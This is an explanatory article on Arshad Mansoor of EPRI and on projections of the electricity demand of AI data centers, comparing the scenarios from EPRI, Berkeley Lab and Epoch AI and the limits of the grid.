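# Arshad Mansoor on AI data centers and electricity demand

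## Arshad Mansoor, EPRI and the link between AI and electricity

Arshad Mansoor is an electrical engineer and the president and chief executive of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organization funded mostly by the electricity industry. He argues that artificial intelligence is raising electricity demand faster than utilities can expand the grid, and that data centers, which house the computers that run AI, could close much of the gap by using less power at critical hours. He also argues that AI can help utilities run the grid. EPRI's analysts publish projections and trial results relevant to these claims, and Mansoor's remarks are sometimes less precise than their reports.

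### Career and institution

Mansoor earned his first degree at the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, then a master's (1992) and a doctorate (1994) at the University of Texas at Austin, specializing in power systems. According to DTECH's *Arshad Mansoor*, a conference biography, he directed engineering at EPRI's Power Electronics Application Center and later headed EPRI Solutions, a former subsidiary, before he led research on power delivery. He holds five US patents in power electronics and distributed energy resources (small local sources such as batteries and rooftop solar panels). He joined EPRI in 1999 according to the UNC Institute for the Environment's *2023 Cleantech Keynote Speaker* (2023), but in 2006 according to Pumps & Systems. His years at the subsidiary may explain the difference.

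Mansoor was senior vice president for research and development when EPRI (2019) named him president from 1 January 2020. He also became chief executive on 1 January 2021. He still held both posts in April 2026, when Innovation Zero's *Arshad Mansoor* listed him for conference sessions on data centers and on AI and climate.

EPRI was founded in 1972 and is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It had more than 1,400 staff and a research budget of just under $500 million, according to *Arshad Mansoor Interview*, an episode of the podcast GridTalk (Rosenberg, 2023). EPRI said in 2019 that its member companies generate and deliver about 90% of US electricity. Executives of these companies also lead its board. The American Public Power Association reported that the head of the Nebraska Public Power District had become chair, with executives of Exelon and Southern Company as vice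 chairs. The two previous chairs named in EPRI's 2019 and 2020 announcements also ran utility companies.

EPRI calls itself independent, and this arrangement doesn't make its findings wrong, but it does affect how to read them. Utilities gain large new customers when data centers connect, technology companies want to connect soon, and both groups take part in EPRI's programs. A finding that the two should cooperate suits both. Households, who may share the cost of new lines and plants, have no comparable role. EPRI's *APEX* describes a forum to which EPRI invites regulators, national laboratories and nongovernmental organizations, although the forum's stated purpose includes speeding the adoption of industry innovation. Evidence from people outside EPRI and its programs therefore deserves extra weight.

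Mansoor makes his case mostly to people in the energy business, through EPRI's annual Summer Seminar, industry conferences, podcasts and online posts. Much of what he has said about AI came in talks or quick commentary, which is partly why his numbers are rough.

### Power, energy and peak demand

Suppose a data center draws 400 megawatts (MW) when its computers are busiest. A megawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which the site uses electricity, and 1,000 MW make one gigawatt (GW). If the site's demand, or load, averages 300 MW over the 8,760 hours of a year, it uses about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, or 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), of energy. The utility has to size the substation, lines and generating capacity for the 400 MW peak rather than the average, even if the site reaches that peak for only a few hours.

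If the operator limits the site to 300 MW during the 50 hours of the year when the grid is most strained, the site gives up at most 5,000 megawatt-hours, about 0.2% of its annual energy. In return, the grid has to supply the site with a quarter less power in the hours that determine how much equipment the grid needs. Mansoor's argument for flexibility rests on this asymmetry. He made a general version of it to Rosenberg in December 2023, before he applied it to data centers. He said that transmission lines should not run at only 40% of what they could carry, and that utilities should get more out of existing equipment while they wait for new lines.

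Peaks also move after the utility has built for them. In a talk that the institute's magazine covered in EPRI Journal's *When Knowledge Demands Power* (2025), Mansoor said that a rack of chips which used to draw 30 kilowatts was heading for 1.2 MW, a fortyfold rise, and that chips change every three to five years. A substation designed for 400 MW might have to serve 600 MW five years later. (The building's load does not rise fortyfold with the rack's, since the owner can install fewer racks. At 1.2 MW each, about 330 of them would use up 400 MW before any allowance for cooling.)

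The AI part of the load comes from training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and for a leading model it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. The distinction affects how easily a data center can reduce its power use. Harvey Michaels, a lecturer at MIT, argues in Energy Central's *AI, Data Centers And Load Growth* that operators can steer training away from the relatively few hours when the system is constrained. Inference is harder to postpone when a user is waiting for an answer. EPRI, introducing its paper *Unlocking Hidden Grid Capacity to Support the Digital Economy*, now attributes AI's growth primarily to inference, whereas Mansoor's best-known account of the problem concerned training.

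### The transformer and the brain

Mansoor dates the change in electricity demand to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He told Rosenberg that US demand had grown by 10% in 20 years and that grid operators now expected it to grow another 10% in four. He named AI as a primary cause and said that an AI-powered search takes three to five times as much computation as an ordinary one. In the same answer, he also cited the new factories that federal subsidies were bringing to the United States. He returned to this cause at the 2025 seminar, where he spoke of 50 GW of demand from reindustrialization that most US utilities had left out of their plans.

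Mansoor explained why AI needs so much electricity in a post that Energy Central quotes, published on 20 June 2024 on an online forum called the Electricity Brain Trust. He wrote that the demand comes from training generative AI with the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 in "Attention Is All You Need". At the seminar a year later, he summed up the paper's insight as context, meaning that a computer has to consider how each word relates to its sentence, its page and the whole book.

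That is a fair description of what a transformer does, but it omits the feature that matters most for electricity, which is that engineers can divide the work among thousands of chips. Earlier language networks also used context, but they read text one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the last. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at the same time, using an operation called attention. Once more chips reliably produced a better model, developers had a reason to build data centers the size of power stations.

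Mansoor then said that AI developers are trying to replicate the human brain digitally, with parameters acting as synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He put the brain at about 500 trillion synapses, GPT-3, "released in November 2022", at around 150 billion parameters, and GPT-4 at about 1.5 trillion. He thought a model with 500 trillion parameters was conceivable soon, but that it would need a massive amount of power.

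The details need correcting. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and its size was 175 billion parameters. November 2022 is the date of ChatGPT, which ran on a later model, and Mansoor seems to have merged the two. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4 when it released the model, so 1.5 trillion is an outside estimate. None of this would matter much if parameter count were a good guide to electricity use, but on its own it is a poor one. A standard approximation for the computation needed to train a transformer is

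C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses on each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, C comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Train a model of the same size on ten times as much text, and the computation rises tenfold while the parameter count stays put. Many newer models also activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the headline size overstates the work. To get from computation to energy, one divides C by the number of operations that the chips perform per joule, which improves with each generation, and adds the electricity for cooling. A model with 500 trillion parameters would be about 330 times the size Mansoor gave for GPT-4. Its training could take far more than 330 times the energy, or far less.

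A more serious problem with the analogy is that a human brain runs its 500 trillion connections on about 20 watts, so the number of connections cannot be what makes AI use so much power. The difference lies in the hardware and in how developers train and use AI. Mansoor allows for this in his post, where he looks to more efficient analog training methods in the long run. For the near term, he called for a framework for operating large data centers flexibly, and four months later EPRI launched DCFlex, its initiative to test the idea.

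Mansoor's colleague Jeremy Renshaw, EPRI's executive director for AI and quantum computing, gave a fuller list of what drives AI's electricity consumption. He testified on 12 June 2025 before the energy subcommittee of the House science committee, at a hearing on nuclear power for AI. In *Written Testimony*, Renshaw (2025) named the size and design of models, the volume and type of training data, the amount of inference, the use of step-by-step reasoning, and the efficiency of the hardware. He said efficiency had improved, but growth in the scale and complexity of models had outpaced it. He acknowledged that any forecast depends on many assumptions.

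Renshaw also said that the load of some AI data centers spikes as equipment switches on and off, like that of a steel mill, while a traditional data center's load is flat. Annual energy totals don't show these spikes. Operators can sometimes move computing to another place or time, he said, and could run their backup generators when the grid is strained. He was cautious about advanced reactors. Many designs can vary their output to follow such a load, but companies have yet to build most of them, and the first of each kind may run late and over budget. Mansoor had been similarly cautious in 2023, when he told Rosenberg that the first small commercial reactor to supply the grid would most likely arrive around 2030.

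### AI as a tool for the grid

Mansoor also says that AI can make up for some of what it takes from the grid. He told the 2025 seminar that the "one holy grail" for AI is "the orchestration of flexibility". An electric car can charge at two in the morning instead of six in the evening, a battery can discharge at dinnertime, and a factory can pause a process. Each shift is tiny, and the difficulty is deciding which of perhaps hundreds of thousands of devices should shift, and when, while keeping every power line within its limits. Mansoor saw EPRI's role as standardizing how the devices communicate.

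EPRI does such work mainly through the Open Power AI Consortium, which it launched on 20 March 2025 at a conference held by the chipmaker NVIDIA (EPRI, 2025). According to Latitude Media's *EPRI launches consortium to wrangle the wild west*, utilities and vendors were developing their own models with little coordination. The consortium set out to produce shared models and datasets for the power sector, give members a protected environment for testing applications, and help utilities use them. Its founders included Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company, the Korean and Saudi national utilities, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and NVIDIA. By June 2026 it had more than 250 members, as Bolo AI (2026) reported when it joined, and technology providers slightly outnumbered utilities and energy companies.

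Its output so far is modest beside that roll. At the launch EPRI announced a first set of models for electric power, which it had developed with NVIDIA and the AI company Articul8, and promised early access to them. Yet EPRI, on its website *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, still asks readers to "stay tuned" for its power-sector language model. The most substantial result is a test of other companies' models. EPRI (2025) had 94 specialists write more than 2,100 questions on 35 power-sector topics, then ran each model three times, first on multiple-choice questions, then on the same questions with web search, and finally on open-ended versions. In slides for a consortium meeting, EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), the institute set out the scores of four models, with harder questions counting for more:

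| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Without a list of options to choose from, the models scored 21 to 36 points lower. On the expert-level questions alone, the top models scored between 46% and 71%. EPRI Journal sensibly advised utilities to start by using AI for drafting and summarizing, where mistakes are easy to catch, and to keep engineers in charge of anything that affects safety or reliability. All four models date from 2025 and their makers have since released newer ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

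The consortium's benchmark results are also a poor guide to whether AI could coordinate a city's batteries and car chargers, which requires optimization under physical limits rather than answering an engineer's questions. EPRI has come closer to that problem in other work. In a March 2026 webinar from its transmission program, EPRI (2026) described a competition, using data from the Irish power system, to see whether AI can speed up unit commitment, the calculation that decides which power plants should run and when. It also showed two assistants for staff. aLLarMa lets control-room operators question grid alarms in plain English. Raphson takes an engineer's objective, proposes a plan for approval, runs batches of grid simulations and drafts the report. EPRI made the strong claim that aLLarMa's safeguards "eliminate hallucinations", but gave no measured error rate.

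Both assistants leave the decisions to people, and utilities have practical reasons to keep it that way for now. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work, but that uneven results and a lack of audit trails limited wider use. One expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A utility can accept that in a draft report, but it would be much harder to accept in software that decides whose car charges on a given night.

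## How much electricity data centers will use

In March 2024, at the CERAWeek energy conference in Houston, Mansoor told The Hill that "this feels like mid 1980s in terms of demand growth". As he had with Rosenberg, he attributed the growth to new factories and ChatGPT. He said estimates of future power needs had shot up between November 2021 and November 2022.

Mansoor's comparison conveyed the mood among utilities but not the size of the increase. EPRI's analysts have since projected data-center demand three times, twice in 2024 and once in 2026. EPRI (2024) quoted David Porter, a vice president, rather than Mansoor when it announced the first projection. Porter also spoke for the 2026 update, according to the American Public Power Association. The figures below are therefore the analysts' work, and Mansoor's own numbers need to be treated separately.

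### The 2024 scenarios

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (May 2024) starts from an estimate that US data centers used 152 TWh in 2023, about 4% of the country's electricity. It then projects their use to 2030 at four steady growth rates. The rates came from market research and experts EPRI had hired, and were based on data available in November 2023.

| Scenario | Annual growth | Origin of the rate | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
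|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | Statista's projection of the industry's financial growth, made before ChatGPT | 196 TWh | 4.6% |
| Moderate | 5% | An expert assessment for EPRI | 214 TWh | 5.0% |
| High | 10% | A McKinsey estimate and another expert assessment | 296 TWh | 6.8% |
| Higher | 15% | An expert assessment that assumed rapid AI growth and limited efficiency gains | 404 TWh | 9.1% |

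The calculation is compound growth over seven years. At 10% a year,

152.1 × 1.10⁷ ≈ 296 TWh

The percentages in the last column also depend on an assumption that all other US demand grows by 1% a year. If new factories raise that rate, as Mansoor expects, data centers will account for a smaller share even if they use the same amount of electricity.

The scenarios differ widely because the industry's history supports both the low and the high ones. From 2010 to 2017, US data centers did much more computing on roughly the same amount of electricity because companies moved work from small server rooms to large cloud facilities and operators used less energy for cooling. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. The average fell from 2.5 in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2018 and has barely changed since.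 The low scenario is plausible if efficiency gains resume and few people adopt AI, while the highest assumes the opposite.

In October 2024, EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* presented another set of scenarios. Growth rates of 6%, 12% and 18% put data centers at 5% to 11% of US electricity demand in 2030. The analysts called these "what-if" scenarios and warned readers not to treat them as forecasts.

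### The electricity in one query

EPRI's May report said that a ChatGPT request takes 2.9 watt-hours, about ten times the 0.3 watt-hours of an ordinary Google search, but the report's scenarios don't use this figure. News coverage repeated the comparison, including *Data centers may use 9 percent of US electricity by 2030* (Quinn, 2024). Five months before the report, Mansoor had said that a ChatGPT request takes three to five times as much computation as a search.

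EPRI took the 2.9 from a 2023 commentary in the journal *Joule* by the researcher Alex de Vries, who had not measured it. De Vries started from an outside estimate of how many servers ChatGPT needed, which implied 564 megawatt-hours a day if they ran at full power, and divided by an estimated 195 million daily requests:

564,000,000 Wh ÷ 195,000,000 ≈ 2.9 Wh

Both inputs describe early 2023. The figure for a Google search is older still, since Google published it in 2009.

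Later figures are about a tenth as large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that a typical request to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, used about 0.3 watt-hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34 that June but didn't show how the company had calculated it. In August 2025, Google reported a measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app, including cooling and idle machines. By these figures, a short AI query uses about as much electricity as EPRI assumed for a search. Long reasoning tasks, videos and agents that work for hours use far more, which a median for text prompts doesn't reflect.

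The correction lowers some of the alarming totals. EPRI cited an estimate that using a language model for every Google search would take 29.2 TWh a year, or 8.9 watt-hours a search. At 0.3 watt-hours, the same searches would need about 1 TWh. But using less energy per query has not reduced AI's total consumption. EPRI put AI at 10% to 20% of data-center electricity in May 2024 and at 15% to 25% in February 2026, when data centers' total electricity use was also higher.

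### The 2026 update

For the February 2026 update, EPRI's analysts stopped extrapolating from growth rates and counted projects. Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, collected data for each state on data centers that were running, under construction or planned. They then made three assumptions about how many would be operating by 2030, which EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) sets out:

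| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

EPRI projects that data centers will use about 380 to 790 TWh a year, up from 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. That is an average load of 43 to 90 GW. Total US electricity demand would grow by 2% to 3.6% a year, compared with 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. The federal Energy Information Administration expects 2% growth in both 2026 and 2027, driven by data centers and manufacturing (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). That is at the bottom of EPRI's range for demand growth.

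EPRI describes its new projections as about 60% higher than those of 2024, probably meaning its October 2024 scenarios. In a slide deck, EPRI (2026) plots the new range beside 2024 lines labeled Low, Medium and High, the names used in October. October's paper put data centers at about 4% of US demand in 2023, or 150 to 160 TWh. Growth of 6% a year from there gives 225 to 240 TWh in 2030, and growth of 18% gives 480 to 510 TWh. The new projections of 380 and 790 TWh are 55% to 70% above those figures. *Powering Intelligence*, a short brief on the update by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, links to the better-known May report, but the 60% can't refer to that report's scenarios of 196 and 404 TWh. The new projections are nearly double those, so applying the 60% to them would understate the increase.

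Data centers' share of electricity use also varies widely by state. Virginia is the only state where they already use more than 20% of the electricity, at just over 25%. The brief projects 39% to 57% for Virginia in 2030, and the FAQ projects 41% to 59%. EPRI has not explained the difference, but in either range data centers could use more than half of the state's electricity. In the Medium scenario, Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming also pass 20%. Developers are looking beyond established markets for places with available power and land, particularly for large AI training centers.

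EPRI now projects that, under current policy, natural gas would meet most of the new demand. In the High scenario, companies build gas plants at more than twice the recent average rate. The October 2024 analysis included more wind and solar because it assumed federal tax credits that Congress cut back in 2025. EPRI estimated then that by 2035 each extra megawatt-hour for data centers would cause 61% to 84% less carbon dioxide than the average megawatt-hour on the grid at the time. It now expects each extra megawatt-hour to cause about as much as today's average, unless data-center owners commit to carbon-free power. If owners matched their use with carbon-free supply in every hour, most of the capacity added in the model would be renewables and batteries, with new nuclear plants where feasible.

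At CERAWeek, Mansoor predicted record building of wind, solar and batteries, "more and more gas", and delays in closing coal plants. Solar has kept growing despite the change in policy, according to the title of Walton's article.

### Berkeley Lab's count of chips

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024 and, in its main case, will use 649 TWh in 2030 (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). The lab uses manufacturers' shipments to estimate how many servers and AI chips are in use, multiplies by the average power each draws, and adds cooling and other overheads. Combining all the low or all the high assumptions gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh for 2030.

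These figures allow a check on EPRI's May 2024 scenarios. Growth of 15% from 152 TWh gives 175 TWh in 2024, and EPRI's later estimate for that year was 177 to 192. It looks as though demand overtook the top scenario within a year. However, the later estimate includes cryptocurrency mining, which the May report left out. Mining used about 110 TWh worldwide in 2022, and by EPRI's account the US share of bitcoin computing had surged to 38% in 2021. The American part could easily be tens of terawatt-hours, enough to bring the later estimate back below 175. (The boundary may be less clear than this suggests, since EPRI said that its October paper, which counts mining, built on the same underlying data as May's.)

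Berkeley Lab's estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is a better test of EPRI's scenarios because it also excludes cryptocurrency mining, and it is above the highest of them. Most of the gap comes from the starting point. Smith and colleagues find that use grew by 14% from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 168 TWh in 2023, while EPRI started from 152 TWh. EPRI's highest growth rate was about right for the first year but now looks too low. In the lab's main case, use grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 300 TWh, a level that EPRI's 10% scenario did not reach until 2030.

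Berkeley Lab's and EPRI's estimates for 2030 differ more in terawatt-hours than in percentages. Berkeley Lab's range of 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity is within EPRI's range of 9% to 17%. But the lab's lowest figure, 521 TWh, is well above EPRI's 380 TWh, even though EPRI counts more kinds of facility. The percentages are similar because the lab divides by a much larger national total, about 5,500 TWh, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability. EPRI's figures imply a total of roughly 4,200 to 4,650 TWh. Using EPRI's total, the lab's main case would be 14% or 15% of US electricity rather than 11.8%.

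That disagreement is about factories, vehicles and buildings, so it bears on Mansoor's point that "data centers are huge, but they're not alone". Using NERC's forecast, Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers would account for only a third of the growth in demand from 2024 to 2030, while all other demand would rise by 926 TWh. Mansoor's 50 GW of reindustrialization, running constantly, would use 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as the 457 TWh that data centers add in the lab's main case. These figures support his point, with two reservations. NERC may have counted more data centers than the lab did, in which case some of the "other" growth is data centers too. Its forecast also implies total growth of about 5% a year, far above the 2% that the Energy Information Administration expects for 2026 and 2027.

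Berkeley Lab's estimates have their own weak points. One is how hard the chips work. The lab calculates a server's average power as

average power = (busy power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

An inference server that draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle averages 3.6 kilowatts if it is busy 20% of the time. If it draws 3 kilowatts when idle and is busy 30% of the time, the average rises to 5.1. When Smith and colleagues made similar changes to their assumptions for AI inference, the 2030 total rose from 649 to 782 TWh with no additional chips. Cutting chip deliveries by 15% had a smaller effect, lowering the total from 649 to 578 TWh. Few operators publish data on utilization or idle power, and the experts the lab consulted gave estimates of idle power ranging from 20% to 50% of the maximum.

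Shipments are uncertain too. The lab's estimate for 2024 was at the low end of its previous range, partly because its data supplier had lowered its estimate of AI chip shipments. The main case also assumes that every custom AI chip, such as Google's own designs, ends up in the United States, which probably overstates US demand. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and projected only about 430 TWh for 2030.

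### Projects that may never be built

Counting projects may overstate future demand because many of them may not be real. In July 2024, the consultancy E3 raised the possibility of a bubble. Its *Load Growth Is Here to Stay, but Are Data Centers?* (2024) includes a projection of demand if the industry was then near the top of a "hype" cycle. That timing looks wrong so far, because EPRI has since reported record development and Berkeley Lab's figures show growth speeding up in 2025, but a later peak remains possible.

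EPRI's earlier papers make much of the case against using announced projects to estimate demand. In May 2024, its analysts wrote that a utility often receives several requests for one project, from the owner and from developers hoping to win the owner's business. They added that utilities in several places may receive inquiries about the same project. In October, they declined to base scenarios on applications to utilities. They called these likely upper bounds because so many were duplicate or speculative. Sixteen months later, EPRI based its scenarios on projects under construction and in planning.

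EPRI replies that announced capacity is a "pipeline indicator", not a forecast of peak demand. New data centers take years to reach full use, and their actual peaks are usually well below the stated maximum. The analysts also discount projects by stage in their three scenarios. Even so, Thomas Wilson, the update's lead author, acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed" in an interview for *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026). Marshall also cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may be late or never open because of limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment.

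The discounts are a reasonable way to correct for double counting, but the percentages are assumptions rather than measured completion rates. They are also more convincing for the Low scenario than for the High one. A developer may apply to three utilities for one data center but will build it only once, so projects under construction are mostly free of duplicates. The Low scenario relies heavily on those projects, and it still shows data centers using about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. Delays would have to be long to change that, because a site that opens in 2028 instead of 2026 still counts. The High scenario depends on the completion of every project in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning, where duplicates and speculation are most likely.

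Berkeley Lab's results offer some reassurance because the same chip can't be shipped to two sites. But chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so most of the shipments behind the 2030 figure are forecasts. The lab also does not model what happens if the grid cannot supply the power. Chip forecasts and construction plans depend on the same companies' expectations for AI, so both projections would be too high if those companies cut their spending.

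Mansoor's own figures are harder to interpret. At the 2025 seminar, he mentioned "50-gigawatt, 100-gigawatt numbers thrown around" in the United States and a British queue of 60 GW. He presented these as figures he had heard, and did not say whether the American ones meant average load, peak load or the capacity that developers had requested. An average load of 100 GW would amount to 876 TWh a year, more than EPRI's High scenario. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers use only about half of their requested grid capacity on average, so 100 GW of requests would mean about 438 TWh a year, close to EPRI's Low scenario.

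## Whether electricity limits the growth of AI

Electricity could limit AI in three ways. The country might generate too little energy over a year, one site might need more power than the local grid can carry, or the power might arrive years after the computers are ready. Mansoor has mentioned all three, but he stresses the delay.

### Size and speed

At the 2025 seminar, Mansoor showed how many substations Con Edison, New York City's utility, had built over 70 years. "100 gigawatts seems like a lot," he said, according to EPRI Journal. "But we have done it." By "we" he must have meant the whole industry, since Con Edison's own peak demand is only about 13 GW. All US power plants together can generate about 1,300 GW, so another 100 GW would add about 8%, a large but not unprecedented increase. But what utilities built over 70 years is weak evidence of what they can build in five, and Mansoor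 went on to say that the "need for speed" means asking what is possible in the next 12 to 18 months. He expected much of that near-term capacity to come from spare room in the existing grid.

Mansoor has warned that within five years new chips could need more power than a substation can supply. This problem concerns the power at one site, but it is again partly a problem of timing.

EPRI puts the lead time for a data center at one to two years and for new transmission at four years or more. Epoch AI (2025) also found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. But the median power plant waited 55 months for its grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, according to the magazine Works in Progress, which blames a backlog of connection studies rather than a shortage of energy.

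The two periods start at different points, however. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which leaves out the time the developer has already spent on land, permits and an agreement with the utility. The real gap is probably smaller than the difference between two years and four and a half.

### From computation to power

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared under contract to EPRI, is the most detailed projection of how much power a single site might need. It estimates the peak power of frontier training runs, the computations that produce the largest AI models of their time. The press release, *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Finds Surging Power Demand* (2025), quotes Mansoor on the remedy, a "build-to-balance approach" that combines new infrastructure with flexible data centers. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, commented on the projection itself,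 saying that the power needed for training would soon rival the output of the largest nuclear plants.

The most power-hungry runs at the time were those for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained in Memphis on at least 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. An H100 has a rating of 700 watts, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that:

100,000 chips × 1,500 W = 150 MW

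OpenAI had trained GPT-4 two years earlier on a cluster that drew 22 MW. Across the leading models, power has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018. (EPRI Journal wrote that it had "more than doubled over the past decade". It more than doubled every year, which over a decade means a thousandfold increase.)

Epoch's analysts explain this growth with a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

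Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. If it quadruples and nothing else changes, the run needs four times the power. Chips that do 40% more operations per joule reduce the power needed, and so does making the run 26% longer, because a smaller cluster can then do the same work. These were roughly the historical rates, and together they multiply power by 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3, close to the growth that Epoch observed.

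For the years to 2030, the analysts chose new values for each term:

- They kept compute growing at 4.2 times a year, the rate since 2018.
- They put efficiency gains at 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical estimates, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for the most widely used AI chips. The higher one adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could double the operations per joule once over the five years.
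- They cut the growth in run length to 10% to 20% a year. Many recent runs took around 100 days, and a run that goes on for more than 14 or 15 months loses to one that starts later on better chips with better algorithms.

The slowest and fastest combinations are then

4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3

4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9

The analysts also drew all three rates at random from their ranges, letting compute growth vary between 3.6 and 4.9. The middle result was 2.6, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

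The projection is higher than the historical trend mainly because the analysts expect run lengths to grow more slowly. This is its weakest step, because the formula assumes that a developer that can't make its runs much longer will build a bigger cluster, when it may settle for less compute. The analysts acknowledge this and offer the historical rate of 2.2 as a more cautious alternative. A separate dataset of AI supercomputers gives a slightly lower rate, 1.95.

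EPRI and Epoch AI put the power demand of a frontier training run at 100 to 150 MW in 2025, 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's own summary gave a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. Compounding from the 150 MW in Memphis for five years gives a much higher figure, because the 2030 projection starts from only about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. According to an appendix on method, the analysts got that starting point by fitting a trend to the five largest models at each point in time, then shifting it upward to approximate the largest run.

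| Starting point, early 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line, 80 MW | 0.9 to 2.0 GW | 4.1 to 16 GW |
| Memphis cluster, 150 MW | 1.6 to 3.7 GW | 7.7 to 31 GW |

Fitting a line to many models is more reliable than extrapolating from one, but it means the published range describes a typical leading company. A company as far ahead of the trend as xAI was in 2025 would need nearly twice as much power.

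The analysts projected that AI data centers in the United States would grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. One of their methods starts from the $371 billion that the largest cloud companies were due to invest in AI data centers in 2025. If about half of that is spent on chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each, the companies get some five million chips, which need 10 GW at 2 kilowatts each. If this spending keeps growing by 40% a year, the method gives 50 GW in the United States by 2030. If it grows by 5% a year, the method gives 30 GW. The methods based on chip supply give 60 to 70 GW. All the methods assume the same starting point and that half the world's AI capacity is in the United States, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

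The analysts estimated how much power developers would want if they kept scaling up, but did not model whether utilities could supply it, so none of this shows that electricity will limit AI.

### Doubts about the projection

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. It had trained the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, on roughly 3 MW, with about a tenth of the compute of a comparable model from Meta. The release alarmed American AI companies, but Latitude Media observed that the alarm had faded within months, while orders for gas turbines kept growing. The release did not surprise Epoch's analysts, because better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold every year for a decade, and developers had used the savings to train better models. A tenfold saving amounts to about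 two years of that progress. All the big US cloud companies raised their AI spending plans after DeepSeek's release. This pattern depends on larger training runs continuing to produce better models, and the analysts found little sign of a plateau.

Cost is a more serious objection. The price of training a frontier model has risen 2.4-fold a year, and the Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion. After five more years at that rate, a single cluster would cost more than $500 billion, well above what all the large cloud companies together planned to invest in AI data centers in 2025. The analysts concede that compute can't keep quadrupling and that its growth will almost certainly slow by the 2030s. The figures for 2028 are therefore much more reliable than those for 2030.

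Developers may also shift their chips from training to inference, because reasoning models can improve by doing more computation before answering, without a larger training run. The analysts replied that reasoning models need training too, and that better training makes each later answer cheaper, so developers have reason to keep the two roughly balanced. OpenAI's projected computing costs for 2024 fit this view, with $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. This reply now looks weaker than the others, because EPRI itself attributes AI's growth mainly to inference. Such a shift wouldn't reduce total demand, but it would weaken the case for gigantic sites, because servers in different places can answer different users.

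### Ways around the local grid

A developer can also split one training run among several data centers. The sites have to exchange updates to the model constantly, so they need a lot of fiber between them, and longer distances slow training. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, and has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. In principle, sites thousands of miles apart could stay synchronized. The analysts suggested that companies still planned such large campuses because they had not yet used up the places with good grid connections.

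Splitting a training run across several sites reduces the power needed at each site but not the national total. Whether it shortens the wait for power depends on where the grid is constrained. Two sites 20 miles apart can use different substations but may still depend on the same overloaded transmission line.

Data centers can also generate some or all of their own power on site. xAI ran gas generators in Memphis while it waited for a larger grid connection. The think tank IFP argued that this "behind-the-meter" generation was the most viable path to 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that on-site generation will serve more than half of the data centers added each year by 2028. According to the analysis, the grid still supplies most data centers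 but can't add capacity fast enough for the largest customers.

If they are right, the grid can't grow as fast as data centers, as Mansoor says, but AI doesn't necessarily have to wait for it. Developers that buy their own power plants avoid only part of the delay, because turbines are also backlogged. They also have less need for the bargain Mansoor proposes, in which a developer gives up some power at critical hours in exchange for an earlier grid connection.

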